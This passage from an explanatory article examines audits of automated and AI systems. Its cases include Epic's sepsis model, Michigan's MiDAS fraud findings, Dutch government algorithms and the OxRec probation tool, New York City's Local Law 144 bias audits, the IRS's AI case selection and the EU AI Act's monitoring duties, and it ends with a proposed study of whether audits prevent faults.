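The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, so a good or bad result at one hospital doesn't show how well a tool will work at another. For example, if Michigan used Emory's alert score of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. An earlier follow-up found that the original model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital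 factors*.

The newer study has a weakness common in audits that use outcome criteria. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so it missed untreated cases. Alerts may also have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate. Recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. The study also did not test whether the model saves lives.

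In August 2025, four years after the first study's poor results were published, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version of the model, but more than 100 still used the original. Some may have tested the original on their own patients and found it good enough, but Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally.

### Michigan's false accusations of fraud

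From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to decide, often without human involvement, whether unemployed people had obtained benefits by fraud. The state demanded that people accused of fraud repay the money, plus penalties of up to four times the original amount. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost wages, cars and homes. When their lawyers challenged the accusations, the state could not produce evidence.

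Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the fraud findings under review were wrong. The Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gave the count as 20,965 of 22,427. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed every remaining unappealed case from the period and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

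| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, reported December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review: computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review: computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85% figure is a better estimate of how often the computer was wrong by itself, because it covers far more cases. In all, the agency overturned 43,928 findings, according to MIRS News Service, or about 70% of those in the full review. An investigator's involvement evidently helped, but not enough, since the agency still overturned 44% of the findings in which one took part. The two groups may also have differed in other ways.

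The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't due but had not intended to commit fraud. Intent was the right criterion because the accusation was of fraud. An auditor who checked only for overpayment would have approved many of the fraud findings that were later reversed.

Appeals had already pointed to the problem. In February 2016, the state's Auditor General reported that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). Although successful appeals are usually a poor guide to the overall error rate, they were a fairly good one here because most findings in almost any group of cases would have been wrong.

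A very small audit could have caught this. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, a random sample of 50 from the first month would have included about 42 wrong ones, and a reviewer who asked for evidence of intent would have repeatedly found none. The system ran for 22 months. The agency later reversed about 34,000 of the computer-only findings, or about 1,550 for each month it ran.

The checks that did happen came too late to prevent the harm. The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in August 2015, after public criticism and six months before the Auditor General's report. The 93% figure came from the agency's own review, which Congressman Sander Levin had requested. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state moved the agency's director to another job in January 2017. The refunds announced that August totaled $20.8 million. In January 2024, more than ten years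 after the first accusations, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people.

### Algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, worked out a set of basic requirements for algorithms with government organisations, which had no such list. Its *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied these requirements to nine algorithms then in use. The audit was not prompted by a scandal about a particular system.

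Three of the nine algorithms met every requirement. One decides whether drivers are medically fit, one matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and one checks benefit payments. The other six each failed at least one requirement. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when incidents are likely. The national identity office couldn't verify for itself whether its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

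These findings were mostly about the organisations' controls, not the accuracy of the algorithms' recommendations. The auditors did not report how many passport photographs the algorithm wrongly rejected, and an organisation could fail on access rights while giving every applicant the right answer. The auditors also chose the nine algorithms partly because they posed high risks to citizens, so the two-thirds failure rate cannot be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms.

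The minister responsible for digitisation promised immediate action in response to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), but the court called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". It also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the office that handles personal care budgets did so, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

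A more recent Dutch inspection did examine outputs. Probation officers used a tool called OxRec to estimate whether suspects and convicted people would reoffend, and judges use the officers' reports when deciding on sentences and early release. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors reported that the formulas for suspects and for convicted people had been swapped since 2018. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) adds that the tool handled drug use badly, ignored serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. In most cases it underestimated the risk.

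*Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's own summary, says the swap led to a wrong assessment in about a quarter of recommendations. DutchNews.nl puts the figure at 20%. The service used its algorithms in about 44,000 cases a year, so if the lower figure applies to all of those cases, almost 9,000 assessments a year would be wrong.

Someone could have found the swapped formulas by calculating the scores for ten files by hand with the correct formula and comparing them with the tool's. In 2020, outside researchers warned that OxRec's use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling. That concern was reasonable, but it was about which facts the formula should use, and the probation service was already applying the wrong formula to each group.

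The probation service suspended OxRec. The service's director could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. The inspectors' figure doesn't show whether this happened, because it covers only the tool's assessments and not what judges did with them. The government plans to bring OxRec back after repairs.

### New York City's yearly bias audits

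The sepsis study and the Dutch inspections were optional, but New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires regular audits. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

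The audit's main measure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long used four-fifths (0.8) as a rough benchmark for possible discrimination, so 0.75 would normally raise concern. But Local Law 144 doesn't require a ratio of at least 0.8, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.3, and still meet its duty to have an audit.

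The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1. The ratio is very imprecise for small groups. If the tool selects 160 of 400 men and 12 of 40 women, the ratio is again 0.75, but by the usual margin of error the women's true selection rate could be anywhere from 16% to 44%, and the true ratio anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.1.

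Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance*, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law.

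Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had an audit they could find. The published ratios probably give too favourable a picture, because an employer with a poor ratio has an incentive to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

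In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The same kind of recheck exposed false pollution reports in Gujarat, and this one is probably the most useful test of the law so far.

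DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers who advise employers, still listed the enforcement gaps among the main developments in the field. The city has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees. The study may lead to better rules, but it doesn't require any employer to do more now.

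The city's own agencies have a similar problem with disclosure. In August 2026 the Comptroller published an audit of how they govern AI, and City & State (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to say which AI tools they use. A spokesperson responded that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools, which is progress, but auditors cannot examine tools that agencies leave off the list.

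### Missing records at the IRS and delayed duties in Europe

In 2026, the inspector general for the US tax agency, the IRS, reviewed five AI systems that help the agency choose its cases. ExecutiveGov reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments written under older guidance. For four of the five, the IRS had no records of testing the data's quality. Staff said they had checked the data and found it fit for use, but an auditor can't verify that without records. The database that supplies these systems also has a warning on its web page against relying on it in place of the original records for operational decisions.

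This review of paperwork doesn't show whether the systems select the right taxpayers. To learn that, an auditor would have to sample the cases the systems selected and a random set of those they didn't, then have examiners review both without knowing which was which. The results also don't describe the IRS's AI in general, because the five systems came from an inventory of 225 AI uses and the inspector general looked only at high-impact ones.

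Another weakness is that agencies can miss the compliance deadline without consequence, so the rule won't do much to make them keep records. Federal agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum requirements for high-impact AI, including impact assessments, and were supposed to stop using any system that fell short. The IRS agreed to finish its assessments by November 2026, seven months late, though it has better reason than most agencies to hesitate before switching these systems off, since it would still need some way to choose cases.

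The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI to monitor their systems after selling them (*post-market monitoring*), keep audit trails and report serious incidents. Organisations that use the systems must also monitor them and retain logs. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the National Law Review.

But these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, companies will do the post-market monitoring of their own products, though the logs could help independent auditors a great deal.

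### What the published cases leave out

News coverage of these audits can make serious faults seem more common than they are, because a scandal gets far more attention than a clean result. Suppose auditors examine 100 systems and find serious faults in 10. If newspapers cover nine of the bad results and one of the good ones, their readers will think that 90% of systems fail, not 10%. Auditors also tend to look where they already suspect trouble, as in Michigan.

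The published cases are also biased in the other direction, because organisations seldom publish their own bad results. A hospital that tests a model, finds it useless and quietly turns it off will not appear in any count of failures. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the published cases can't be used to estimate how common serious faults are. They do show that such faults can last a long time in important systems, as OxRec's did for about eight years.

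Few auditors return to check whether anything has changed. The sepsis researchers went back to Michigan's hospital, but to study a new version of the model. Checks of Meta's housing advertisements took place every four months but covered only the company's totals. The Netherlands Court of Audit used to publish a regular report on what ministries did with its recommendations. In 2025 it kept those findings in an internal database instead (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2025), making it harder for outsiders to see whether old faults remain.

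Much of the research on AI audits describes how to do an audit without doing one. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to the software and setting around it. Almost two-thirds of them proposed or discussed an approach rather than applying an existing one. The review covers only this kind of audit, and its search ended in 2024, so there may be more applied work by now.

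Almost no study compares audited AI systems with similar unaudited ones, which is the largest gap in the research. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether an audit caused even a clear improvement. Epic's new model was better than its old one, but the company might have made the improvements without the 2021 study.

### Whether audits prevent faults

Supporters of audits can reasonably argue that the main benefit never appears in a report. A clinic that expects an auditor in October may test its system in August, find that it misreads dates and fix it. The auditor finds nothing, and the audit looks like a waste of money. A vendor may also take more care with an update if it knows someone will compare the old and new versions. If this happens often, counting the faults auditors find will greatly understate what audits achieve.

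There is some evidence from outside AI that audits can change behaviour, since factories in Gujarat polluted less once their auditors had an incentive to report truthfully. The evidence from AI is thinner. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools because of the city's audit requirement, Local Law 144, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. So even the prospect of an audit can change behaviour. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the employers may have gone back to unaudited recruiters who are more biased than the software.

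The argument that audits deter faults also needs testing, because auditors can use it to claim success however many faults they find. An auditor may find none because the audits prevented them or because the auditor is lenient. Telling which is true requires measuring the error rate independently, both where audits take place and where they don't.

A health department introducing audits of AI prescription renewals could choose at random which clinic chains start now and which start two years later, since it probably couldn't audit every chain in the first year anyway. Reviewers would judge a random sample of renewals from both groups by the same criteria, without knowing which group a file came from. The chains that start later would have to keep the same logs but would not see their results, though the department would have to step in if reviewers found a patient in danger.

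The study would need to be large. If audits cut the error rate from 4% to 2%, reviewers would need about 1,250 renewals from each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the drop. A drop from 4% to 3% would take about 5,800. Clustering within chains would raise these numbers. With 20 chains in each group and 290 files from each chain, even slight clustering (a ρ of 0.01) would make those 5,800 files only as informative as about 1,500 independent ones. The department should therefore add more chains before it adds more files from each chain.

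The researchers would also have to count the chains that stop using AI or claim that their system falls outside the rules. If the worst systems leave the audited group, its error rate will fall even when no remaining system gets better. Patients may be safer without those systems, but the department would need to check what replaced them before it credited the audits with the improvement.
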